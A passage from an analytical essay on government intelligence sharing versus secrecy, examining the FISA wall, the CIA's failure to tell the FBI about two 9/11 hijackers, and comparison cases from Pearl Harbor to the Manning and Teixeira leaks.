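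The Commission also wanted to make one official responsible for both sharing information and protecting it. Officials who favoured sharing and officials who favoured security worked under separate chains of command that met only near the top. Small disputes therefore went unresolved, large ones went to senior managers with little time for them, and security usually won.

The 2009 discovery rules adopted part of this plan by requiring agencies to make most reports discoverable and justify each refusal. But the head of each agency appoints its stewards, so the agency that produced a report still decides first, and the DNI steps in only on appeal. Congress could not easily change this by statute. When George W. Bush signed the 2004 intelligence reform law, he asserted that the President's power to control access to national security secrets comes from the Constitution, according to the Congressional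 Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information*.

It makes sense for the producer to assess the risk of sharing information and for somebody else to weigh that risk against the need. The producer's officers know best which details would expose a source, and the Commission itself warned that even accidental disclosures can kill agents and make obsolete technical systems that cost billions of dollars. Allies also supply information on condition that it goes no further, and the large leak of State Department cables to WikiLeaks in 2010 showed the danger of opening files too widely. But the producer is badly placed to judge how much the hospitals need the information, since it does not run pharmacies. Corbett and Danoy were still proposing a version of this division in 2022, with a central clearing house under the DNI.

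### How the wall grew

The wall between intelligence investigators and criminal investigators had a different purpose. It protected people from surveillance, and it began with a statute.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) lets a special court approve wiretaps on suspected spies and terrorists. The government has to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An ordinary criminal wiretap requires evidence of a crime and has to meet stricter conditions. Congress did not want prosecutors to use FISA to avoid the rules for criminal wiretaps, so it required officials to certify that "the purpose" of a FISA wiretap was to obtain foreign intelligence.

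Read strictly, those words might have ruled out any wiretap that officials also hoped to use in a prosecution. Sales traces how Congress, the Justice Department and the courts settled on a looser test, under which foreign intelligence only had to be the "primary purpose". This allowed more surveillance, but judges then had to work out which purpose came first. One obvious clue was who was running the investigation. If prosecutors were advising the FBI's intelligence agents, a court might decide that the criminal case had taken over and exclude the evidence.

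The Justice Department tried to avoid this risk in 1995. In March its deputy head, Jamie Gorelick, issued instructions separating certain intelligence and criminal investigations connected with the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. In July the Attorney General, Janet Reno, issued procedures for the whole department. These still required the FBI to tell prosecutors about evidence of serious crimes, and allowed prosecutors to give advice as long as they did not direct or control an intelligence investigation. But officials worried that advice would look like control, and contact between the FBI and prosecutors fell sharply. FBI agents also began withholding information from one another, and in August 2001 some applied the restrictions to material that the rules did not cover.

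The wall grew through a series of precautions. Judges interpreted the statute, the department guessed how judges would apply that interpretation, and officials shared even less in case the department had guessed wrong.

In October 2001 Congress relaxed the test so that foreign intelligence only had to be "a significant purpose" of the wiretap, and it allowed intelligence officers to consult criminal investigators. The FISA court reimposed some of the separation in May 2002, and the government appealed. That November the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review ruled for the government in *In re Sealed Case*. It held that the 1978 statute had never required the wall for crimes such as spying and terrorism, but that the government may not use FISA solely to prosecute someone for past crimes.

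The worry behind the wall was reasonable, and some scholars thought the reforms went too far. The law professor William Banks, whom Sales cites, accepted that agencies needed to share more but called the push to coordinate intelligence and law enforcement "overreaching".

### Rules or habits?

The history of the wall suggests that officials' caution about a rule can block more information than the rule's text does. Corbett and Danoy found a similar pattern in the sharing of information with foreign partners. Several former senior US intelligence executives they interviewed named policy as a primary impediment. One said that the United States has security policies and only "information sharing exceptions to those policies".

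But much of what these officials described was habit. ODNI strongly encourages producers to let disclosure officers decide on foreign release, and those officers also decide on unmarked reports. Corbett and Danoy nevertheless describe NOFORN as the default in practice. A busy analyst cannot easily reconcile the overlapping directives, and NOFORN is the safe choice. The interviewees agreed that the greatest obstacle for an individual analyst was the extra work of preparing a version that allies could read. In the Defense Department, the job of disclosure officer often went to analysts with minimal training and no time for it. Australia's Defence Intelligence Organisation, by contrast, makes its finished reports releasable to the Five Eyes by default and requires very senior approval for a more restrictive marking.

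The response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine is stronger evidence. Corbett and Danoy report that the United States shared far more intelligence with its allies once political leaders wanted it to. It did so under the existing general rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* still lists the 2009 version of the rules on discovery, the 2012 version on tear lines and the 2013 version on foreign release.

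This evidence is limited because all the interviewees favoured more sharing, and Corbett and Danoy set out to make the case for it. Rules and habits also overlap, since analysts may fall back on NOFORN because the rules are complicated and carry penalties for mistakes. Clearance delays are a separate problem. Agencies miss their own clearance targets because they lack working computer systems and reliable records, and a change of attitude alone would not fix that.

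Better data may already exist, because ODNI requires agencies to set up a way to count how often they approve and deny requests to pass on ORCON reports. Many refusals would mean that the rules and the people applying them are stopping reports that others have asked for. Few requests would probably mean that most analysts have stopped asking.

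## What was withheld before 11 September 2001?

Counts of refused requests would miss the cases in which an agency did not know there was anything to ask for. The best documented case involves Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, who hijacked American Airlines Flight 77 with three other men and crashed it into the Pentagon. The CIA knew by March 2000 that Mihdhar had a US visa and that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The FBI, which was responsible for finding terrorists inside the United States, learned both facts in late August 2001.

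The inspectors general of the Justice Department and the CIA, who investigate their own organisations, separately reviewed what happened. The fuller account is the Justice Department's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005). Its chapter on this case, *Two September 11 Hijackers*, draws on more than 70 interviews and gives most of the staff invented first names, such as "Dwight" and "Donna".

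The Justice Department's inspectors found that the CIA had been slow to pass on three facts:

| Fact | CIA learned | FBI learned |
|---|---|---|
| Mihdhar had a US visa | January 2000 | 22 August 2001 |
| Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles | March 2000 | 22 August 2001 |
| A source had linked the suspected organiser of a bombing to a meeting that Mihdhar attended | January 2001 | 22 August 2001, formally on 30 August |

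They also counted five occasions on which the FBI learned something about the two men or could have done so.

### The unsent message, January 2000

In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA) found signs that several members of an "operational cadre" with links to al-Qaeda would soon travel to Malaysia. It told the CIA and the FBI. The CIA identified one of the travellers as Mihdhar and received a photocopy of his passport, which contained a multiple-entry US visa. He had given New York as his destination on the visa application.

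Dwight was an FBI agent on loan to the CIA unit that tracked Osama bin Laden. On 5 January 2000 he read about the visa and began drafting a formal message to FBI headquarters and its New York office. Only the unit's supervisors could release such messages. At about 4 p.m. a CIA desk officer, Michelle, added the note "pls hold off on CIR for now", using the CIA's term for a report to a particular agency. She attributed the instruction to John, a deputy chief of the unit. In mid-January Dwight emailed John to ask whether the message was "a no go" or whether he should rewrite it. The inspectors found no reply, and a month later the message was still a draft.

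About three hours after adding her note, Michelle sent a cable to several CIA stations saying that Mihdhar's travel documents had gone "to the FBI for further investigation". She told the inspectors that somebody else must have told her this, but she could not remember who. The inspectors found no trace of the documents at the FBI and concluded that it had not received them. The CIA's inspector general could not confirm whether the FBI had received them.

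The FBI did receive some of the information. James, a CIA officer working at FBI headquarters, briefed two FBI supervisors on Mihdhar's movements in Malaysia. He then emailed colleagues a record of exactly what he had told the supervisors, in case the FBI later complained. The record does not mention the visa, although he had already opened Dwight's draft and three cables about the visa. The FBI put what it heard into a briefing for its director, an email and a note in someone's calendar, none of which other agents could search.

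In March the CIA learned that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles on 15 January. One CIA office replied that it had read this "with interest". Nobody told the FBI or asked the State Department to put Hazmi on its watchlist. Being on the list could have led officials to stop him at the border.

Between January and March 2000, 50 to 60 people read at least one of six cables about the two men's travel, according to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005). They included managers, junior staff, officers overseas, and people on loan from the FBI and the NSA. Only weeks earlier, the CIA had reminded its field offices how to nominate suspects for the watchlist. The inspector general blamed excessive workload, unclear responsibilities and mismanagement, and found that the CIA had no working system for watchlisting. Each reader may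 also have assumed that somebody else had acted, although the inspector general did not suggest this.

The reason Dwight's message never went out is less clear. The CIA's inspector general thought the message was "apparently" in the wrong format or needed editing. Dwight's offer to rewrite it fits this explanation, but he made the offer without knowing what was wrong. The Justice Department's inspectors could not determine the reason. Everyone involved, including Dwight, told investigators that they did not remember the draft. CIA records do not show that John ever opened it.

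Rivalry may have been a motive, but the records neither prove nor rule out that someone wanted to keep the FBI off the case. Eric, an FBI supervisor who joined the bin Laden unit in 1999, said he "walked into a buzz saw" of hostility from CIA staff. But the unit sent more than 1,000 such messages between July 1999 and September 2001, most of them to the FBI, and FBI staff on loan had drafted over 150 of them. A unit determined to keep information from the FBI would not have done that. Eric was himself a deputy chief with the power to release messages, and he opened Dwight's draft about two hours after Dwight started it. The records do show that a supervisor's power to hold a message stopped this one, and that nobody then took responsibility for it.

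### Two lodgers in San Diego, 2000

Mihdhar and Hazmi moved to San Diego in February 2000 and did little to hide. They opened bank accounts, took flying lessons and got driving licences in their own names, and Hazmi was in the local telephone directory. Omar al-Bayoumi, a Saudi living in the city, found them a flat and co-signed the lease. The FBI had opened a preliminary inquiry into Bayoumi in 1998 and closed it in June 1999 after finding nothing to support the suspicions about him. In May 2000 the two men moved into the home of an FBI informant.

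The informant's handler, Stan, said that the informant had mentioned two Saudi lodgers called Nawaf and Khalid. Stan said he had asked for their surnames, never received them and let the matter drop. The informant gave conflicting accounts of what he told Stan. Stan argued that the Attorney General's guidelines barred him from going further. The inspectors agreed that he had no grounds to open an investigation, but FBI policy allowed him to find out who was living with his informant.

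Stan had partly misread a rule, but no rule required him to ask for or record the lodgers' names, and his colleagues disagreed about what they would have done. The San Diego office's priorities also mattered, because it still ranked terrorism fourth, behind drugs, white-collar crime and violent crime, although FBI headquarters had made it a top priority in 1998. The CIA did not tell the FBI about the visa, which would have given the bureau a reason to look for the two men. But the FBI also had its own information about where they were living and did not record it.

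### The photograph, January 2001

In October 2000 suicide bombers attacked the USS *Cole*, an American destroyer, in Yemen and killed 17 sailors. FBI agents in New York were looking for the suspected organiser, known as Khallad. The FBI and the CIA shared a source who knew about him, and in December the source picked him out of a set of photographs. Max, the FBI officer responsible for the source, was present, but they had no common language. The CIA officer doing the interview had the source repeat the identification for Max's benefit.

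A few weeks later the same CIA officer showed the source two surveillance photographs from Malaysia. The source was 90% sure that one of them showed Khallad, which would have linked the *Cole* bombing to the gathering Mihdhar had attended. The officer reported this in an internal cable, but the CIA left it out of the report it sent to other agencies.

CIA editors removed details of sources and methods from such reports and chose what else to pass on, but Max and the New York agents believed that the reports contained everything a source had said. The two agencies had agreed that the CIA would write up most of the interviews, to avoid duplication, so the FBI had no record of its own to check.

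Cofer Black, who had run the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, told Congress in 2002 that the FBI had access to the information "from the beginning". The inspectors disagreed. Max's 34-page summary, written that month, describes the interview at length but does not mention the photographs. On 1 February two FBI agents came to question the source specifically about Khallad. They did not learn of the identification, although the CIA officer who had obtained it was in the room.

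The CIA had wanted sole control of the source, partly because it feared that the FBI would expose him in a criminal trial. This gave the CIA a motive to withhold information, but the inspectors found no evidence that it did so for this reason. The clearer cause was that FBI staff misunderstood how the CIA reported information.

The source had also misidentified the man in the photograph, who was Hazmi. Khallad appeared in another picture that the source never saw. The mistake would still have pointed the FBI to the right meeting.

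### The New York meeting, June 2001

By May 2001 John was working at FBI headquarters. He gave three of the Malaysia photographs to Donna, an FBI analyst on the *Cole* case, who wanted to know whether they showed a suspect called Fahd al-Quso. John had recently opened the cable about Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles, and he knew that somebody had identified Khallad in a photograph. He did not remember talking to Donna, but said he would not have mentioned the identification because he had not confirmed it.

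On 11 June Donna took the photographs to a meeting with the *Cole* agents in New York. Mary, an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA unit, and Peter, a CIA analyst, also came. Nobody had written an agenda. The agents expected the CIA to share information, while the visitors expected a brainstorming session. The agents asked for more about Mihdhar and the photographs, but Donna could not answer most of their questions. One agent, Scott, said she refused to answer because of the wall. Donna said she had told them all she knew about the photographs.

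She did withhold NSA reports she had found that linked Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. The FISA court required the NSA to flag any report based on intelligence wiretaps. Identifying those reports would have caused delays, so the NSA put a warning on everything it sent the FBI about terrorism. FBI staff then needed approval from NSA lawyers before showing any of it to criminal investigators.

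The NSA said it usually answered such requests within one to five working days. Donna did not ask for approval until 27 August, eleven weeks after the meeting, and the NSA gave it by the end of the next day. The NSA had sent the same reports to the FBI's New York office more than a year earlier.

Donna thought that originator control prevented her from leaving the photographs with the agents. John told the inspectors that she could have shared them with anyone in the FBI, and would have needed the CIA's permission only if foreign officials were going to see them. Neither seems to have known that Yemen had received copies in January.

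Two rules, one real and one misread, therefore limited what the agents learned. The inspectors put more weight on poor preparation. Donna had few answers because she had not asked the CIA for them, and neither she nor Scott did much to get them afterwards.

### The search, August 2001

In May John had asked the CIA to look again at the Malaysia meetings. The job went to Mary, who had to fit it around urgent work on threats in Yemen. On 13 July John found the cable about Khallad and asked managers at the Counterterrorist Center whether they could send it to the FBI. They took until 30 August. On one day in late July, Mary found a cable about Mihdhar's visa and opened Michelle's cable, which said that the FBI already had the information. The visa may therefore not have seemed new to her.

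On 21 August Mary read about Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. She checked with a customs official, who found that Mihdhar had re-entered the United States on 4 July, and she told Donna the next day. By 24 August both men were on the State Department's watchlist.

Donna asked the New York office to open an intelligence investigation. Her request contained NSA material that criminal agents could not yet see, but a supervisor forwarded it to Scott, and she asked him to delete it. Scott wanted a criminal investigation, which would have had more agents and faster subpoenas. According to Donna, an FBI lawyer sided with headquarters and added that no criminal agent could attend an interview with Mihdhar. On 29 August Scott wrote to her, "Someday someone will die." She replied that these were the rules and that everyone was frustrated.

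No law stopped a criminal agent from attending. FBI headquarters was following a stricter version of the wall than the law required, because it expected the court and the Justice Department to object to anything looser. Mihdhar had also falsely stated on his latest visa application that he had never been to the United States. Nobody noticed that the FBI could have avoided the problem by opening a criminal case on that statement alone, since the application carried none of the restrictions on NSA material.

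The search also had few resources. Donna telephoned the New York office to stress the urgency, but marked her written request "routine", the lowest priority. The office gave the case to Richard, who had never run an intelligence investigation. He began work on 4 September, after finishing another urgent task. He checked six Marriott hotels because Mihdhar had said he would stay at a Marriott. On 10 September he wrote a request for help from the Los Angeles office, and it went out the next day.

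### Why FBI staff inside the CIA did not solve the problem

The four FBI employees working in the bin Laden unit in January 2000 each opened at least one document that mentioned the visa. They told the inspectors that they did not recall learning of it and often only skimmed cables. Apart from Eric, they could not release a message, and they were not allowed to pass on the CIA's information without permission, even by telephone.

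They also had no clear duty to look for information the FBI needed. The agencies had written agreements about their travel expenses, timekeeping and medical cover, but not about their work. Their FBI offices judged them on their FBI jobs. Dwight concentrated on terrorist financing. Malcolm, who came from the New York office, thought of himself as its "eyes and ears" but read only the cables whose subject lines interested him. Mary worked as an ordinary CIA desk officer.

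Some CIA staff assumed that the FBI staff working alongside them were reading the cables on the FBI's behalf, so they felt less need to send the information themselves. The FBI staff said that this was not their job, that there were too many cables, and that their CIA colleagues would have stopped trusting them if they had behaved like "moles".

The same misunderstanding arose in the other direction. A CIA officer in the FBI's New York office printed out useful reports and left them in a secure room for agents to read. The agents thought he would bring them anything relevant, but he said that it was not his job to "spoon feed" them.

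The FBI also lacked the equipment to use much of what the CIA might have sent. Its main computer system could not hold information classified above Secret, and one New York squad of up to 25 people shared a single secure telephone.

The arrangement could work. The first FBI agent in the unit, who served from 1996 to 1998, said he had no trouble getting permission to share information the FBI needed. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General recommended that the FBI agree with the CIA on written duties for the employees and have them evaluated by someone who saw their daily work. That would have made someone responsible for checking whether Dwight's message had arrived.

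### The CIA officers' reply

In the *Joint Response to OIG Report* (2005), seventeen officers whom the CIA's inspector general had criticised wrote that nominating people for the watchlist was the job of field offices, not headquarters, and that the CIA had nominated more people than any other agency. They accused the inspector general of judging with hindsight and ignoring how little money and staff they had. The inspector general's office had inspected the Counterterrorist Center in August 2001 and, by their account, described it as well run but under strain. They complained that they could not keep a copy of the report criticising them or search the emails and cables behind it.

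The complaint about resources is fair. According to Zenko's *Top Ten Findings of the CIA Inspector General's Report on 9/11*, the inspector general himself estimated that fewer than 49 CIA analysts worked on al-Qaeda before the attacks. The seventeen argued that blaming junior officers for these conditions would teach staff to avoid risk.

Their claim that FBI officers "had the information about both men" as soon as the Center did is weaker. CIA records show that none of the FBI staff in the unit opened the March 2000 cable about Hazmi's flight. The FBI staff who knew about Mihdhar's visa had tried to pass that information on through Dwight's message, but the CIA had not sent it. In their reply, the officers do not explain why the message was not sent, and refer readers to an earlier response.

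The Justice Department's inspectors had no authority over the CIA and could not search its databases. They learned of Dwight's draft only in February 2004, when they noticed its title in a list of documents that FBI staff had opened. James and Stan refused to speak to them. The inspectors therefore had good evidence of who opened which document and when, but little of why people acted as they did.

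### Could sharing have prevented the attacks?

Neither inspector general found that the government had specific warning of the plot, and the CIA's inspector general found no "silver bullet" that would have let the agencies predict or prevent it. But the CIA had enough information to justify looking for two men, Hazmi and Mihdhar. Mary understood the information's importance as soon as she read about Hazmi's flight, and the FBI knew within a day. If Dwight's message had gone out, the FBI would have had 20 months to look for Mihdhar instead of 20 days.

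The CIA Office of Inspector General concluded that earlier watchlisting could have kept Mihdhar from re-entering the country in July 2001. Surveillance of the two men might also have revealed their flight training, their money and their links to other hijackers. The seventeen officers answered that nobody can know this, and noted that the plotters had carried on when another member could not enter the United States.

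Keeping Mihdhar out might not have stopped the others. Surveillance offered a better chance of uncovering the plot, but the FBI would have had to take the message seriously, find the men, keep watching them, and work out what they were planning. If each step had a 70% chance of success (an invented figure), all four would have succeeded about one time in four. The FBI's record in San Diego and in the August search gives little reason to assume better odds.

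## What do other cases show about sharing too little or too much?

The CIA should have told the FBI sooner about the two hijackers in San Diego, but other well-documented failures do not all suggest that agencies should always share more. Before Pearl Harbor, the Air India bombing and the Manchester Arena attack, and during the early Cold War, agencies kept information from people who could have used it, though the inquiries did not always blame the withholding for what followed. In 2009 American agencies had circulated many of the clues to an attempted airliner bombing, but nobody put them together. In 2010 an army analyst with access to far more information than the job required leaked much of it.

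### Pearl Harbor, 1941

By 1941 American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's messages to its embassies and consulates. They called this material Magic, and only a few people in Washington saw it, because Japan would have changed its codes if it had learned they were broken. A month after the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946) reported to Congress, an official at the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's predecessor, studied its findings on intelligence. The resulting paper, *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), describes what was and was not sent to Hawaii.

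Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, and General Walter Short commanded the army in Hawaii. The War Department sent Short no Magic, the decrypted Japanese diplomatic messages, because it did not trust the army's codes to protect it. The navy occasionally sent Kimmel paraphrases of it. Neither man learned that on 15 November Tokyo had asked for reports on the ships in harbour at least twice a week, at irregular times and with extra care for secrecy. Codebreakers translated that message on 3 December, four days before the attack. Several other messages were still untranslated when the attack came, including Tokyo's first question about some of the fleet's defences.

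The committee accepted that Washington could reasonably keep the full Magic traffic from commanders in the field. It blamed the intelligence staffs for not turning the relevant parts into estimates the commanders could use, which would have worked much as a tear line does now. It warned that secrecy should not be "carried to the point of prejudicing the work of an organization".

But it also concluded that Kimmel and Short already had enough information to judge the danger correctly. Kimmel knew that Japanese consulates had orders to destroy their codes, which most of the expert witnesses took to mean war. On 1 December his own radio unit reported that Japanese warships had changed their call signs after one month instead of the usual six. The next day his intelligence officer told him there was no reliable information on four Japanese aircraft carriers. Kimmel accepted an estimate that they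 were probably in home waters.

Warnings were also delayed or not acted on within Hawaii. On 6 December the FBI gave army and navy intelligence officers the transcript of a telephone call in which a caller in Japan asked someone in Honolulu about aircraft, searchlights and ships. The navy wanted linguists to study it first, and Kimmel did not see it until after the attack. An assistant intelligence officer took it to Short that evening, but Short and his intelligence chief suggested that the officer was perhaps "too intelligence conscious". The next morning radar detected the attacking aircraft 130 miles away, but nobody used the warning. Short had assumed that the navy was flying long-range patrols, while Kimmel had assumed that the army had alerted its radar, guns and fighters.

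The Pentagon's later review put more weight on what Washington had kept back. Dorn (1995) found that the Magic messages might have given the commanders "a greater sense of urgency" and led them to suspect that Hawaii was a target. Officials in Washington thought their war warning of 27 November had put Hawaii on alert, and did not look closely at what the commanders were doing. Kimmel testified in 1944 that no intelligence he had gave him reason to expect an attack on Pearl Harbor, according to *Critical Period*, part of an army inquiry's report. But he had told Washington in February 1941 that a surprise attack there was possible.

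The message about ships in harbour might have changed Kimmel's mind, because it pointed to Pearl Harbor itself and the missing carriers did not. But he would not have learned from it that the army was relying on his patrols. A history by the NSA notes that both the majority and minority reports of the congressional inquiry found fault in Washington as well as Hawaii.

### Venona and President Truman

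In 1943, US Army codebreakers began working on telegrams between Moscow and Soviet offices in the United States. The project, later called Venona, eventually exposed Soviet spies in the American government and the atomic bomb project. The army shared the results with the FBI, which used them to identify Klaus Fuchs and Julius Rosenberg. The army did not formally bring in the CIA until the early 1950s.

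By then the Soviet Union knew about Venona. William Weisband, a linguist at the codebreaking centre, had told Moscow about the work, and Kim Philby, a Soviet spy who represented British intelligence in Washington from 1949, had seen translations. The army's secrecy therefore kept Venona from the CIA for longer than from Moscow.

Whether it also kept President Harry Truman from learning about the messages is disputed. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who chaired a commission on government secrecy in the 1990s, argued that it did. He relied on an FBI memorandum from October 1949, which recorded that General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had agreed to take personal responsibility for telling the President if the contents of the messages demanded it. The memorandum shows that the decision was Bradley's, but not what he decided. Robert Louis Benson and Michael Warner, who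 edited an official collection of Venona documents in 1996, found no definitive evidence that Truman was told. They also noted that he continued to dismiss accusations that the messages supported.

The lack of a record is weak evidence that Truman wasn't told about Venona, since Bradley could have told him in person and written nothing down. Truman received FBI reports about suspected spies. If he didn't know about Venona, he had the accusations without the best reason to believe them. The reader of a tear line can be in the same position, because removing the source also removes much of what the reader needs to judge the claim.

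### Air India Flight 182, 1985

On 23 June 1985 a bomb in a checked bag destroyed, over the Atlantic, an Air India flight from Canada and killed all 329 people on board. Sikh extremists based in British Columbia had planted it. A commission led by John Major, a retired judge of Canada's Supreme Court, reported on the bombing in 2010, and Outlook India published long extracts.

The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), a civilian agency less than a year old, was responsible for assessing threats. It had taken over the work of the security branch of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The RCMP still policed airports and investigated crimes.

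On 1 June Air India's security chief warned its offices by telex that Sikh extremists were likely to hide time bombs in aircraft or registered baggage. The airline gave the telex to the RCMP at Toronto airport, who sent it to their headquarters. An officer there asked CSIS for a new assessment of the threat to Air India, but did not send the telex. CSIS replied that it knew of no "specific threats". The RCMP later incorrectly told a government adviser reviewing the case that it had forwarded the telex.

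The RCMP had also withheld an earlier warning. In September 1984 an informant told it about a plot to bomb an Air India plane and mentioned a man in Duncan, a town in British Columbia, who could make "nitro". The officers told neither their own headquarters nor CSIS. In October the Vancouver police heard much the same story from a second informant and passed it on to both agencies. The RCMP did not tell CSIS that it had already heard the story, so CSIS did not know that two independent sources agreed.

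On 4 June 1985 CSIS officers followed Talwinder Singh Parmar, the leader of the militant group Babbar Khalsa, to Duncan. They heard a loud bang in the woods and mistook it for a shotgun. Parmar and a local man were testing a detonator. The investigator who had led the CSIS inquiry in British Columbia testified that the telex would have helped him understand the noise. A CSIS investigator in Toronto made the connection shortly after the bombing.

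Some failures were inside CSIS. The report of the bang never reached the people who wrote its threat assessments. CSIS took more than five months to get a warrant to tap Parmar's telephone, and then had nobody in British Columbia who could translate Punjabi. A translator in Ottawa reviewed only 33 of the first 83 tapes, according to *Terrorism, Intelligence and Law Enforcement* (2007), a background paper for the commission. CSIS erased tapes soon after processing them, so nobody could check the translations. On 17 June, CSIS moved Parmar's surveillance team to a counter-espionage case.

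According to The Hindu, the commission found that a "competent analyst" with all the government's information would have seen that the flight was at high risk of being bombed. It also accepted expert evidence that the telex alone should have led to tighter security at the airports.

In 1992, however, the committee that oversees CSIS had concluded that the agency had no information from which it could have produced a specific threat assessment for Flight 182. The two findings are compatible because the committee judged CSIS by what CSIS knew, while the RCMP and the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, held other important information. The later commission also thought that asking about a "specific threat" was the wrong question. In 1985 officials used that term for a call that named a target and left no time to investigate, and airports could have improved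 their baggage checks without such a call.

An RCMP witness explained the force's lack of urgency by saying that threats arrived before every Air India flight, and that the force thought the airline wanted extra security without paying for it. The commission also found a wider culture in which agencies managed information to protect their own interests, according to The Georgia Straight's *John Major's Air India inquiry's key findings*. The commission criticised limiting what CSIS told the RCMP to keep the information from being disclosed in criminal trials.

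In *Air India Flight 182*, its response to the commission, the Government of Canada promised closer cooperation between the police and intelligence agencies. A lawyer who had worked for the commission later told a parliamentary committee that the two agencies had largely solved their coordination problems by changing how they dealt with each other. The House of Commons of Canada report that records this testimony also includes the criticism that a later security law, Bill C-51, went too far and opened the "barn doors on information-sharing" at the expense of privacy.

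### The Manchester Arena, 2017

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the end of a concert in Manchester. In the months before, MI5 had received two pieces of intelligence about him but gave neither to the region's counter-terrorism police. The content of that intelligence is still not public.

Saunders (2023) found in *Manchester Arena Inquiry Volume 3* that MI5 should have shared the first piece of intelligence, but thought it highly unlikely that sharing alone would have changed the outcome, because MI5 was responsible for leading the response.

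The more serious mistake happened inside MI5 and concerned the second piece of intelligence. The officer who first assessed it thought it might point to an urgent threat, but did not discuss it with colleagues straight away or write it up the same day. Two colleagues acted promptly when they received the report, but by then MI5 had missed the chance to take an investigative step that might have made it treat the bomber's return from Libya on 18 May as extremely serious. Officers might then have followed him to the parked car that held his explosive. Saunders saw a "realistic possibility" of obtaining intelligence that might have led to the attack being prevented, but could not say that the attack probably would have been prevented.

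While investigating another man, who was later convicted of terrorism offences, the police had found messages between him and the future bomber. The police believed they had given MI5 these messages, MI5 said it had never received them, and neither had kept a record. Saunders concluded the police had probably not sent them, because of human error. He thought the messages would not have made a significant difference to MI5's assessment, which already rested on similar information.

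In early March, MI5's own data analysis also picked out the bomber from many former suspects. Staff scheduled a meeting for 31 May to discuss whether to look at him again, but the attack took place on 22 May. Saunders did not count this as a missed opportunity, because the process would have given investigators nothing new. He was more critical of MI5's rule for deciding which people returning from Libya to investigate, because he thought its threshold was too high.

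### The Detroit airliner, 2009

On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, tried to blow up a plane approaching Detroit, but the passengers and crew stopped him. His father had warned American embassy officials in Nigeria that his son might have become radicalised. Congress had already created the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), whose analysts had a legal right to information on terrorist plots from every agency.

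The Senate intelligence committee found "no intent to limit access" to the reports on Abdulmutallab, according to the Congressional Research Service. Even so, parts of the CIA did not receive everything, some FBI analysts could not open all the relevant reports, and agencies sent out some reports only after his attempted attack. NCTC analysts also failed to connect important reports that they had.

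Two senators, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, blamed the technology. Analysts had to search several databases separately while keeping up with their daily work, and relied on memory to link what they found. The NCTC did not have the technical ability to follow every lead.

The FBI had a similar problem with its own files before an army major, Nidal Hasan, shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas that November. It had intercepted his messages to a suspected terrorist but could not easily link the first ones to those he sent later. A Senate inquiry also found that people on loan to the FBI's terrorism task forces were expected to lead investigations but often lacked access to its databases. The FBI staff on loan to the CIA before 2001 had also been unsure of their role.

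### Manning, Teixeira and wide access

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables and gave them to the website WikiLeaks. The State Department had shared its cables on the military's network for Secret material. That network had between 400,000 and 500,000 users in the Defense Department, few of whom could have needed most of the cables.

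Defense officials told Congress that a major factor in the leak was how much data people could reach "with little or no access controls". Some government systems reportedly had tools that could block large downloads or record who made them, but nobody had switched them on. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2011 that most of the published messages did not come from intelligence agencies, and that nobody had publicly assessed the damage to intelligence work. Other officials feared for the safety of foreigners named in the cables.

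The State Department stopped putting its cables on the network. Intelligence officials described plans to restrict USB drives and CDs, require stronger proof of identity and monitor users for unusual behaviour. Congress passed a bill requiring intelligence agencies to have an automated system for detecting insider threats by October 2013. Blocking removable drives stops a leaker from carrying away a large archive but still lets other users read what they need. Removing the cables also affected people who had been using them properly.

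Tighter controls did not stop Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He posted secret documents, many of them about the war in Ukraine, on the chat platform Discord, and the FBI arrested him in April 2023. An Air Force inspector general's review found that members of his unit had noticed him looking at intelligence he did not need. Some deliberately told security officials less than they knew, partly because they feared the officials would overreact. This was part of the reason he could keep leaking.

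### Can more sharing make security worse?

Sharing can do harm even when nothing leaks. A few weeks after the Detroit attempt, Jennifer Sims, a visiting professor at Georgetown University, and Robert Gallucci, president of the MacArthur Foundation, argued in the *Washington Post* that passing information around takes time and that people garble or drop facts along the way (Sims and Gallucci, 2010). They also argued that sharing gives each analyst more material to search, citing the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's remark that looking for a particular needle in a stack of needles is worse than looking for one in a haystack.

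Sims and Gallucci think that intelligence should help somebody decide faster or better than an opponent, and that a complete picture is often unnecessary. In 1862 a Union soldier found a copy of the Confederate general Robert E. Lee's orders wrapped around some cigars. The Union commander, George McClellan, acted on this single source and pursued Lee to the battle of Antietam. Another Union general, Joseph Hooker, set up the first bureau to combine intelligence from every source, but its analysts could not keep up with Lee's movements at Chancellorsville, and Hooker lost. Sims and Gallucci suggest that when agencies hold back a tip to combine it with others, they may be hoarding it from the person who has to act.

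They would let an ambassador or intelligence station chief who trusted a source give a suspect's name directly to airlines and consular officers. A father's worry might not be enough to keep his son off a plane, but a ticket agent who knew about it might act if the son paid cash and had no luggage.

This is still sharing, and with more people outside government. Sims and Gallucci object to sending everything through analysts first. The Air India telex supports them, because airport security could have acted on it without waiting for any other evidence. The bang near Duncan does not support them, because it meant little without the telex or the informant's story about "nitro", and somebody had to see them together. Sims and Gallucci accept that planning and strategy often require combining information in this way.

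The Congressional Research Service calls need to know versus need to share a "false choice". It argues that information must reach everyone with a genuine need, however many there are, and that agencies can trace who reads what and block mass copying. It concedes that counter-terrorism analysts often cannot know in advance what they will need. Logs and download limits are a good answer to leaks, but they do not help an analyst who has too much to read.

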